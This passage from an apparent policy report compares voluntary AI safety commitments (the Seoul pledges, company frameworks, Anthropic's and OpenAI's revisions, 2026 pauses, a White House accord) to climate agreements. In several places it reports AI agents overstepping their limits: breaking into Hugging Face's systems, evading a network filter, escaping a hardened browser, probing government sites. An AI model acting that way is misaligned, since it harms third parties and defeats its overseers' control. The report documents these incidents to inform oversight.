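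Uncertainty about where the danger begins is another obstacle. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups in earlier experiments coordinated well when they knew the exact point at which disaster would occur. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know it, though they still did better than groups that faced no such threshold. Nobody knows which level of AI capability would be catastrophic. Even if developers agree on a precise limit, a developer that believes the danger begins far above it will still be tempted to exceed it.

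In the laboratory, a player who contributed nothing did not take customers from the others. Suppose a defecting developer also takes 2 from each of the other four. It then gets 20 instead of 12, and with discovery after one year the minimum weight on next year needed to deter it rises from 0.58 to 0.75. However, the four honest developers now get 0 whether they carry on or stop, so they lose nothing by carrying out their threat to stop. Commercial competition therefore makes secret cheating more attractive and retaliation more believable, which makes early detection even more valuable.

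Tingley and Tomz surveyed voters, whereas shaming a company would depend on the reactions of employees, customers, investors and legislators. These groups may react more or less strongly than voters, and the survey doesn't show which.

The example may also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that a developer always loses by slowing alone. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their own work in 2026 without an agreement that required it. If a developer's own benefit from slowing were above 10 instead of 3, for example because it feared losing control of its next model, it would slow whatever its rivals did. If that benefit were 6, the developer would gain only 4 by defecting from the group of five. With defection discovered after one year, the minimum weight on future payoffs needed to sustain cooperation would then fall from 0.58 to 0.33.

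## The 2024 Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen AI companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to write its own rules for dangerous models and publish them before the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The Seoul text has almost no equivalent of the steps that follow a pledge under the Paris climate agreement, such as regular reports, expert review and a new round of pledges.

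### What the companies promised

The full text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an archive of AI laws and policies, has eight numbered paragraphs. Under the first four, each company promises to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models across their whole life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
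- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and monitor how close its models are to them;
- explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds, for example by changing a model's behaviour or by protecting its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft;
- set out what it will do when a model reaches a threshold and, "in the extreme", not develop or deploy the model at all if no mitigation can keep the risk below it.

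The other four paragraphs are looser. Companies pledge to keep investing in their ability to meet the earlier commitments, assign responsibility for them internally, tell the public how they are implementing them, and explain how outsiders are involved. They may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets, but should share it with trusted bodies such as their home governments "as appropriate".

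A Seoul threshold applies to the risk that remains after safeguards, so it does not directly limit capability. A company can train ever stronger models as long as it judges its safeguards good enough. The duty to stop begins only when no safeguard would bring the risk below the company's own threshold, and the company decides when that has happened. The signatories did accept that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", which is a demanding standard if outsiders are to do the assessing.

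### Who signed and who was missing

Nine of the sixteen companies were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu AI from China. A 7 February 2025 update to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) added more companies. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI, which brought the total to twenty.

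Most of China's leading developers did not sign the commitments. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organizers had approached Chinese companies before the summit, and that the companies' absence did not necessarily mean they lacked interest. DeepSeek and Alibaba had still not signed by June 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine developers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI.

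DeepSeek and Alibaba did sign a Chinese counterpart to the Seoul commitments. They were among seventeen companies that agreed in December 2024 to the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, announced by a think tank under China's industry ministry. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* lists Baidu, 01.AI and Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, among the first signatories. Zhipu signed both texts.

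Singer shows that the Seoul and Chinese texts overlap heavily and sometimes use identical language. Both include red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find dangerous behaviour, and openness about what models can and can't do. The Chinese text has more on data security and open-source models, while the Seoul text concentrates on thresholds and what a company does when it crosses one. Singer suggests that Beijing may have found red lines too restrictive when it wanted AI to lift the economy.

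The Chinese promises may matter more than their wording suggests. The industry alliance behind them wrote a voluntary pledge around 2019 and 2020 that became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. But the promises have not led to published safety frameworks. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute found none from DeepSeek or Alibaba, and attributed the two companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to their own leadership on safety.

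### Seoul and the Paris Agreement, feature by feature

The six features that separate one commitment from another give this comparison:

| Feature | Paris Agreement | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the content | Each country writes its own climate plan | Each company writes its own thresholds and framework |
| Legal force | A treaty, with binding duties to submit plans and report, but no duty to hit the target | None |
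| What gets counted | Mostly tonnes of greenhouse gas, in a common reporting format | Any mix of capabilities, risk estimates and safeguards, with no common format |
| Who checks | UN expert reviewers, other governments and a compliance committee | Nobody in particular |
| How commitments change | A new plan every five years, which should go beyond the last, after a global stocktake | Whenever the company likes, if it publishes its reasons, with no duty to go further and no stocktake |
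| How a party leaves | Notice after three years, then normally one more year | No rule |

The Seoul text's closest equivalent to the Paris Agreement's principle of progression is the promise to keep investing in risk management. That promise covers a company's ability to manage risk, so a company could keep it while raising its thresholds. The text also sets only one date, the AI summit in Paris, after which companies had no deadline for producing another document.

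The Seoul commitments are stricter than the Paris Agreement in one respect, because companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below their thresholds. The Paris Agreement doesn't require a country that is about to miss its climate target to close a power station. The Seoul promise is not a deep commitment, however, because each company sets its own thresholds.

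The lack of a common measure is probably the biggest obstacle to turning the Seoul commitments into something like the Paris Agreement. Reviewers can convert most national climate targets into tonnes and add them up. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, quotes company policies that define even the same danger differently. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological weapons refers to meaningful help for novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's refers to extra expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model could cross one of these thresholds and not the others, so reviewers cannot add them up into a stocktake.

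### Who published a framework

The deadline was 10 February 2025, the first day of the Paris summit. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, graded the original sixteen signatories and reported nine days later that ten had not fully kept the promise, including Meta, xAI and Mistral. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, summarizes the same tracker as showing that six companies met the commitments, four partly met them and six fell short.

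METR's list, which covers all twenty signatories, was as follows in December 2025:

| Status | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something else | IBM (a summary of its existing governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

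Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs in place by August 2024. Most of the others came out around the February 2025 deadline. An edition of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* from before March 2025 lists eleven frameworks, including a draft from xAI. The March 2025 edition added Nvidia's, for a total of twelve. Nvidia had joined the commitments only three days before the deadline. xAI released its final version in August 2025, six months late.

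The total was still twelve in December. The latest evidence, which the Future of Life Institute collected up to 3 June 2026, shows that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still published nothing. The institute's index doesn't cover the four other companies in the last row of the table.

Countries' 2035 climate plans happened to be due on the same day as the AI companies' frameworks. The companies were much more punctual than the governments, but the share that delivered stopped at 60 percent, while most of the late climate plans eventually arrived. The late governments probably followed through because the UN's secretariat and compliance committee keep asking for overdue plans, and another round is coming. A company that missed the Seoul deadline received a poor grade from a small non-profit and had no later deadline to meet.

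Counting the signatories that published no framework overstates the problem, because every large American signatory except IBM published one. Inflection AI did not, but it had lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed. Mistral and Z.ai have less excuse for not publishing, since both still compete with the leading companies. DeepSeek and Alibaba never promised to publish anything, which is a more serious weakness.

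### What the frameworks contain

Publishing a framework is also weak evidence that a company has kept its promise to set thresholds and stop. METR's December 2025 comparison found that nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight gave conditions for halting development. Naver, Cohere and Nvidia had no capability thresholds, and Amazon and xAI had no conditions for halting development. Only the frameworks of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all three elements. By that count, six of the twenty signatories had written down the core of what they promised, though the Seoul text also allows thresholds based on something other than capabilities.

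METR checked whether each element was present. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much each framework commits a company to. They scored the same twelve documents against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practices from all twelve frameworks would score 51 percent.

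The low scores partly reflect the benchmark. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a young field may naturally score badly. They also relied on judgement in scoring, and assessed what companies wrote rather than what they did. The 51 percent figure is harder to dismiss, because it uses only practices that at least one company has already accepted. The gap was widest in governance (who decides and who can object), where the best practices would earn 75 percent and the median company scored 20 percent. Only Anthropic documented anything like a dedicated executive in charge of risk.

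All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition, although the Seoul text calls for checkable thresholds. For major decisions such as pausing development, most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" and often left unclear who would make the final decision, whereas the Seoul promise was not to develop or deploy a model at all if its risks could not be kept below the thresholds.

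Unlike a compute cap, a threshold in these frameworks such as "gives a novice real help with a biological weapon" doesn't go out of date as algorithms improve. But the thresholds cover only the dangers a company has thought to list, and most companies scored near zero on processes for finding unknown ones. New START similarly did not cover weapons Russia developed that fell outside its definitions.

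Revision is a bigger problem, because the Seoul text lets companies change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish their reasons. Stelling and colleagues found several commitments that appeared to have weakened without a clear justification, and they recommend change logs so that outsiders can distinguish honest updates from weakened commitments. By mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute had reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

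Outsiders know even less about what happens inside the companies. Anthropic and Meta say they have substantially implemented their frameworks. Anthropic said so in its own answers to the institute's survey, which xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not answer. OpenAI answered that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents.

### How companies kept an earlier set of promises

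Besides the eight paragraphs, the Seoul signatories affirmed a list of good practices, including red-teaming, sharing information, protecting model weights, rewarding people who report flaws, and labelling AI-generated content. The list closely follows eight voluntary commitments that the Biden White House secured from fifteen companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024, so the record of those commitments is the best available guide to how companies treat this part of the Seoul text.

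Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight promises into thirty yes-or-no indicators, using the wording of the commitments themselves. They searched for documents that each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363. The whole team then discussed the rest. The results, rounded, were:

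| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection AI, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The average score was a little over 50 percent. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. The paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent for weight security, but that is impossible given its own company scores. The highest average, 92 percent for labelling AI-generated images and audio, is inflated because half the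 companies made no such models and passed automatically.

A zero in this study means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, which the companies had mostly not promised to publish. Some may have good security and sensibly keep the details private. Palantir and Salesforce also had less reason to protect model weights, since they were not mainly model developers. The study therefore can't establish that companies broke their promises. Its more useful finding is that nobody could tell whether they had, because the White House had set up no mechanism to monitor compliance.

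The pattern also fits Downs and colleagues' argument about easy promises. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than fifteen months to comply, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fitted the first group's business better. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after committing, partly to show whether they changed anything as a result.

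The Seoul text improved on the White House version by asking for a specific document by a specific date. Observers could therefore see on 11 February 2025 that Mistral had published nothing. The White House request that companies "empower" their safety teams had no similarly clear point at which a company could be said to have failed.

### The summits after Seoul

The Seoul text did not require the next summit to check the results, and the Paris summit does not appear to have done so officially. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) describes a summit that shifted its focus from safety towards subjects such as AI's energy use and tools for less common languages. The mood was against regulation, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final declaration, although Britain had helped to broker the Seoul commitments nine months earlier.

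According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations also agreed in Seoul to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including the point at which a model's help with biological or chemical weapons would be too dangerous. Shared thresholds would have supplied the common measure that the company frameworks lack, but the Paris declaration did not include any. The next summit, held in India in February 2026, does not appear to have included an official review of the Seoul promises either. Non-profits have reviewed them instead, but they have no right to see information that companies keep private.

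### The case for a Paris-style agreement

Several people have separately proposed the missing parts. Wang and colleagues want companies to report on their commitments, and Stelling and colleagues want them to explain every revision. The best practices among the twelve frameworks could raise the standard for the rest, since a company can hardly call a measure impractical once a competitor has adopted it. Singer wants Chinese and Western companies to join the same commitments and publish their frameworks side by side. Together with shared thresholds and a stocktake at each summit, these measures would come close to a Paris Agreement for AI companies.

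Supporters of this approach argue mainly that it is politically feasible. Singer calls voluntary promises "temporary scaffolding" that companies on both sides of the Pacific could put up while their governments fail to agree. Voluntary promises also let companies try different methods before anyone knows which one works, and Wang and colleagues accept this benefit despite their results. Promises that companies write themselves can also become law, as has happened before in China, and lawmakers in the European Union and California have since built duties around company frameworks. The best evidence for the Seoul approach may be that it gave legislators something concrete to refer to.

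Perlo draws a harsher lesson from the climate talks, which took two decades of annual conferences to reach the Paris Agreement and its non-binding targets. He thinks AI is moving too fast to repeat that, so he wants governments to start work on binding agreements now and have a draft ready for when the danger becomes clear. He does not accept scientific uncertainty as a reason to wait, since countries began negotiating on the climate before the science was settled. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, welcomed the Seoul promises but said that regulation would have to accompany them, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

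Perlo's history doesn't fully support his conclusion. Kyoto was binding, and he blames its failure partly on an exemption for China that made the treaty unacceptable in Washington. That supports including both the United States and China from the start, whatever the kind of agreement. He is right about speed. Even the first Seoul deadline came almost nine months after the signing, about as long as the five developers in the earlier example could take to catch a cheat if the race had an even chance of ending each year.

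Competition is another reason to doubt that the Paris model would transfer. Several frameworks measure a model's risk against what competitors have already released, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. If one company relaxes its standards, the others may do the same without breaking their own rules. Countries also worry about competitiveness when they cut emissions, but few climate plans allow a country to emit more if its neighbour does.

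The number of parties matters too. In Harstad's model, a handful of developers can hold each other to stricter terms than nearly 200 governments could. Perlo notes that a few countries, mainly the United States and China, control the most advanced computing. Lenient terms might still be needed to bring in the Chinese companies.

The Future of Life Institute reports that by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had expressed support for the option of a pause, on condition that well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under identical and verifiable terms. None offered to pause first or defined what would trigger or end a pause. If the companies meant these conditions, adding reports and stocktakes to the Seoul text would not be enough, because each company would still be writing its own terms.

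## How Anthropic and OpenAI revised and applied their own limits

Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, and both have since reached points where following them meant slowing down. Retreating at such a point tends to be called defection, a word that covers three different acts. A company can break a rule that is still in its framework, rewrite the rule in public and follow the new version, or use an escape clause that it wrote in advance, which leaves the framework intact. Outsiders find a broken rule hardest to spot because the breach usually happens inside the company. They can see a rewrite, though often only after it takes effect. With an escape clause, rivals know from the start how far they can rely on the promise, provided that someone can check the clause's conditions.

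### Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to replicate on their own. Each level required security measures before training and further safeguards before release. Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build stronger models outpaced its ability to meet these requirements. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

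The policy also committed Anthropic to test a model for the next level's dangers after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and at least every three months. It aimed for the tests to trigger early, with a sixfold margin before the real danger. If a model triggered them before the safeguards were ready, training would stop while staff checked for a false alarm. If the alarm was real, training would resume only once the safeguards were in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

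Under its 2023 rules, Anthropic could not loosen its restrictions merely because a competitor had released a stronger model. It measured the danger of its models against tools such as search engines and textbooks, and deliberately left other companies' language models out of the comparison to avoid a "race to the bottom". The rules made one exception, for an "extreme emergency". If, for example, a rogue state was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to prevent it, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case in public as far as possible.

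### The 2026 rewrite

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The most demanding standards are now recommendations, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

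An appendix describes what Anthropic will do in three situations involving its competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
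| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The appendix contains no promise for the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for the rewrite, in which several companies are close together and some have weak safeguards. That is also when a company would lose the most by pausing. In the first situation the appendix does cover, a rival can end Anthropic's obligation by catching up. In the second, Anthropic's promise depends on every leading competitor, so one careless developer can cancel it, just as a single holdout could block the deal in the five-developer example.

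Anthropic's main argument for the change is that no company can control the total risk alone. If a careful developer stops while others continue with weak protections, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The argument is sound, though limited, since a company that slowed alone also lost out in the five-developer example.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. Its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the tests didn't show that they were dangerous either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Politicians in Washington had turned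 towards competitiveness and growth. A single company might also be unable to meet the highest standards. A report by the research organization RAND had described the top level of protection against theft by the most capable states as "currently not possible".

Anthropic says it could have written definitions for ASL-4 and ASL-5, the higher levels it had not yet defined, that were loose enough to comply with easily. It chose instead to change the promise openly, which was better than keeping a promise that required little of it.

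Anthropic was already competing with OpenAI and Google in 2023, when it made the promise with no condition about competitors, so the problem it describes was not new. What changed was its hope that governments would step in before the hardest levels arrived. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, at what it calls reasonable cost, and then rewrote the policy before the more expensive levels applied. Anthropic concedes that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Because it withdrew the promise before having to choose, no one can know whether it would have paused alone at high cost.

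*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, confirms that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The change is therefore more than a clarification. But Anthropic revised the commitment publicly rather than breaking it, and followed its own procedure, which required its board to approve revisions after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public mission. Rivals and customers who had relied on the 2023 wording still lost the assurance it gave them.

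### What Anthropic offered in return

Version 3.0 added more reporting. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, along with a roadmap of safety goals. It describes these as public goals rather than hard commitments and promises to grade its progress on them openly. If it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that rivals are just as dangerous, it must publish that comparison, and its board and the trust must approve the report. A third party checks about once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures.

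The Seoul commitments lacked these parts, which make the policy look more like the Paris Agreement. External reviewers see reports with almost nothing removed and may publish their disagreements. But Anthropic chooses the reviewers, and it is required to use them only when a report covers a highly capable model and redacts so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. In February 2026 it said that none of its models yet required external review, though it was running trials.

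The company also revises its policy far more often than a country revises its climate plan. The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists nine versions, five of them published since February. Some earlier changes also loosened the company's obligations. The October 2024 version extended the normal interval between full tests from three months to six, and replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was well short of a threshold. Anthropic keeps earlier versions online, most with the changes marked, so anyone can see which commitments it dropped. Stelling and colleagues had asked the whole industry to keep such a record.

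### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI dealt with the same problem by writing an exception. In April 2025 it announced that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", as OpenAI put it in a blog post. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's safety framework, sets limits on this. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has done so, and may then lower its safeguards in that area only if:

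- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it. The clause could lead companies to keep lowering their safeguards in response to one another, although OpenAI must stay safer than its rival, which limits how far it could go. If every company adopted the clause, each would still have to be safer than the developer that provoked the change, but that developer might have no safeguards at all, so the standard could be very low. The requirement not to increase overall risk is stricter on paper, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met it.

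The clause may be hard to use honestly because it depends on rigorous knowledge of a rival's safeguards. In a later statement, OpenAI said it makes consequential safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Stating the conditions in advance still helps, because OpenAI can't quietly relax its safeguards and blame a competitor without breaking its own rule about public acknowledgement.

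In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk, arguing that it did not meet the new definition, and moved it to other company policies.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security that would meet a Critical standard. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

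On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model the company had placed at that level. In expert-led tests, Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and taken control of the computer running it. The announcement also stated that the company's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra two days later.

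On a lenient reading, OpenAI kept its promise. The duty to halt lasts only until the company has specified Critical standards, and by the time OpenAI made its finding it had strengthened its controls, held back its largest training run and restricted the model's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It also accepted that its product might become less useful. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

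A stricter reader would point out that Astra had these abilities before OpenAI finished measuring them, and that some Astra training continued after the August warning. OpenAI had written in 2025 that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". On 18 August it was still promising to revise the framework, and two weeks later it used the 2025 definition of Critical to classify Astra. The update seems not to have come in time, although "expect" is weaker than a promise.

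OpenAI did not invoke the clause about rivals in its posts. It argued that Astra was safe enough in its own right, which also put the company within the Seoul promise not to deploy a model whose risks it could not contain. But OpenAI set the threshold, ran the main tests, chose the safeguards and judged that they were sufficient. In its tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly one attempt in twelve got past the model itself, leaving OpenAI's other filters and monitoring to catch it. The framework sets no acceptable rate, so OpenAI had to judge whether this one was low enough.

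### Pauses and delays in 2026

Both companies also held back work they could have continued. These episodes are the best evidence that a developer can restrain itself without a binding agreement.

| Work held back | Trigger | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | A break-in by its own agents, and early evidence that Astra might be Critical | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run |
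| OpenAI, September: training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | An agent that got round a network restriction during training | No end date, only a condition that added safeguards be ready |
| OpenAI, October: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope | Shelved |
| Anthropic, November: pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to the company | At least six weeks, to January 2027 |

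In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In response, OpenAI halted many research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet, then restored them one by one under tighter controls. It also stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks, on the models it was preparing for release. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its new monitoring alone uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

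According to the Press Trust of India, the September pause followed an incident on the 20th in which an agent got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI later said it had paused "at a real competitive cost". At the end of the month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

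Other developers did not respond to OpenAI's pauses by holding back their own launches. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, while OpenAI was holding back its largest run, according to 9to5Mac. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, Reuters reported, two days after the incident that OpenAI gave as the reason for its second pause. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, 9to5Google reported, though at first only some customers could use it. OpenAI itself was already rolling out GPT-6 Astra when the September pause began. The companies had done the work behind these releases months earlier, so the releases don't show that anyone sped up to exploit OpenAI's pauses.

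No accident forced Anthropic's six-week delay. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced it in an essay, saying the company had raised the standards it must meet before training its next generation of models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, had fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems and had built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive work. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If the gap is three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it.

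The delay affects pretraining, the first and largest stage of learning from data. Anthropic can keep selling its existing models, so the commercial cost will come later, when the next model reaches customers. A fair comparison would consider whether rivals also postponed training, which outsiders can't see.

OpenAI's pauses mostly followed events that threatened OpenAI itself, since a company whose agents attack other people's computers faces legal and political trouble whatever its framework requires. The pauses are therefore good evidence that companies stop when the danger is immediate and visible, but weaker evidence that a company would stop for a danger that is still hypothetical and would fall mainly on other people. Anthropic's six-week delay comes closer to that second case, and is the longest either company has publicly reported for such a decision.

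Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, doubts that Anthropic would go much further. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely. He has also called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Anthropic would recognize that it had reached the point where it should stop, or why it would then do so. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant developer.

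Outsiders have mostly had to rely on the companies' own accounts of all four episodes. They cannot yet distinguish a pause for safety from an engineering delay that would have happened anyway, or confirm that paused work stopped. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators access like that of its own employees, and OpenAI followed. Mowshowitz praises the commitment but writes that it has "not entirely survived contact with reality". The companies have let evaluators in but, to protect trade secrets, have not shown them everything an employee would see.

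## The White House Accord and the laws that enforce company-written rules

OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their own work in 2026, but outsiders mostly could not verify this. Two newer arrangements allow outside checks. In September 2026, six American companies promised the White House that they would bring in outside auditors. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have also made companies legally answerable for safety rules that the companies largely write themselves.

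### The Accord's four layers

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the Seoul commitments but did not sign the Accord. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the one-page text, in which the companies state their belief that each of them should:

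1. monitor the capabilities of its models and their alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways;
2. empower an internal team to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work;
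4. designate an independent committee of its board to oversee the process and receive the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that writing the four layers into law may eventually make sense.

The Accord has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks a company can't contain, and no audit result would oblige a company to stop anything. It does add the outside check that Seoul lacked.

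That check is still loosely defined. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the Accord names no auditors, doesn't specify what they must test, sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge. There is also no common testing method, according to Kumari's *US AI accord*. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that companies don't have to publish their audit results. An auditor could therefore find serious faults at one company without its rivals learning of them. In the five-developer example, cooperation depended on how quickly the others learned of a defection, and a private audit doesn't help them learn of it sooner.

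### Is a “morally binding” promise worth anything?

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and critics seized on the phrase. One of them had negotiated binding security agreements with companies for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments that could threaten national security. That critic's article in Homeland Security News Wire, *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, objects to the words "believe" and "should". Government lawyers would strike both from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody could show that a company had broken a sentence that relied on them. The companies use the firmer "will" only for their promise to keep meeting.

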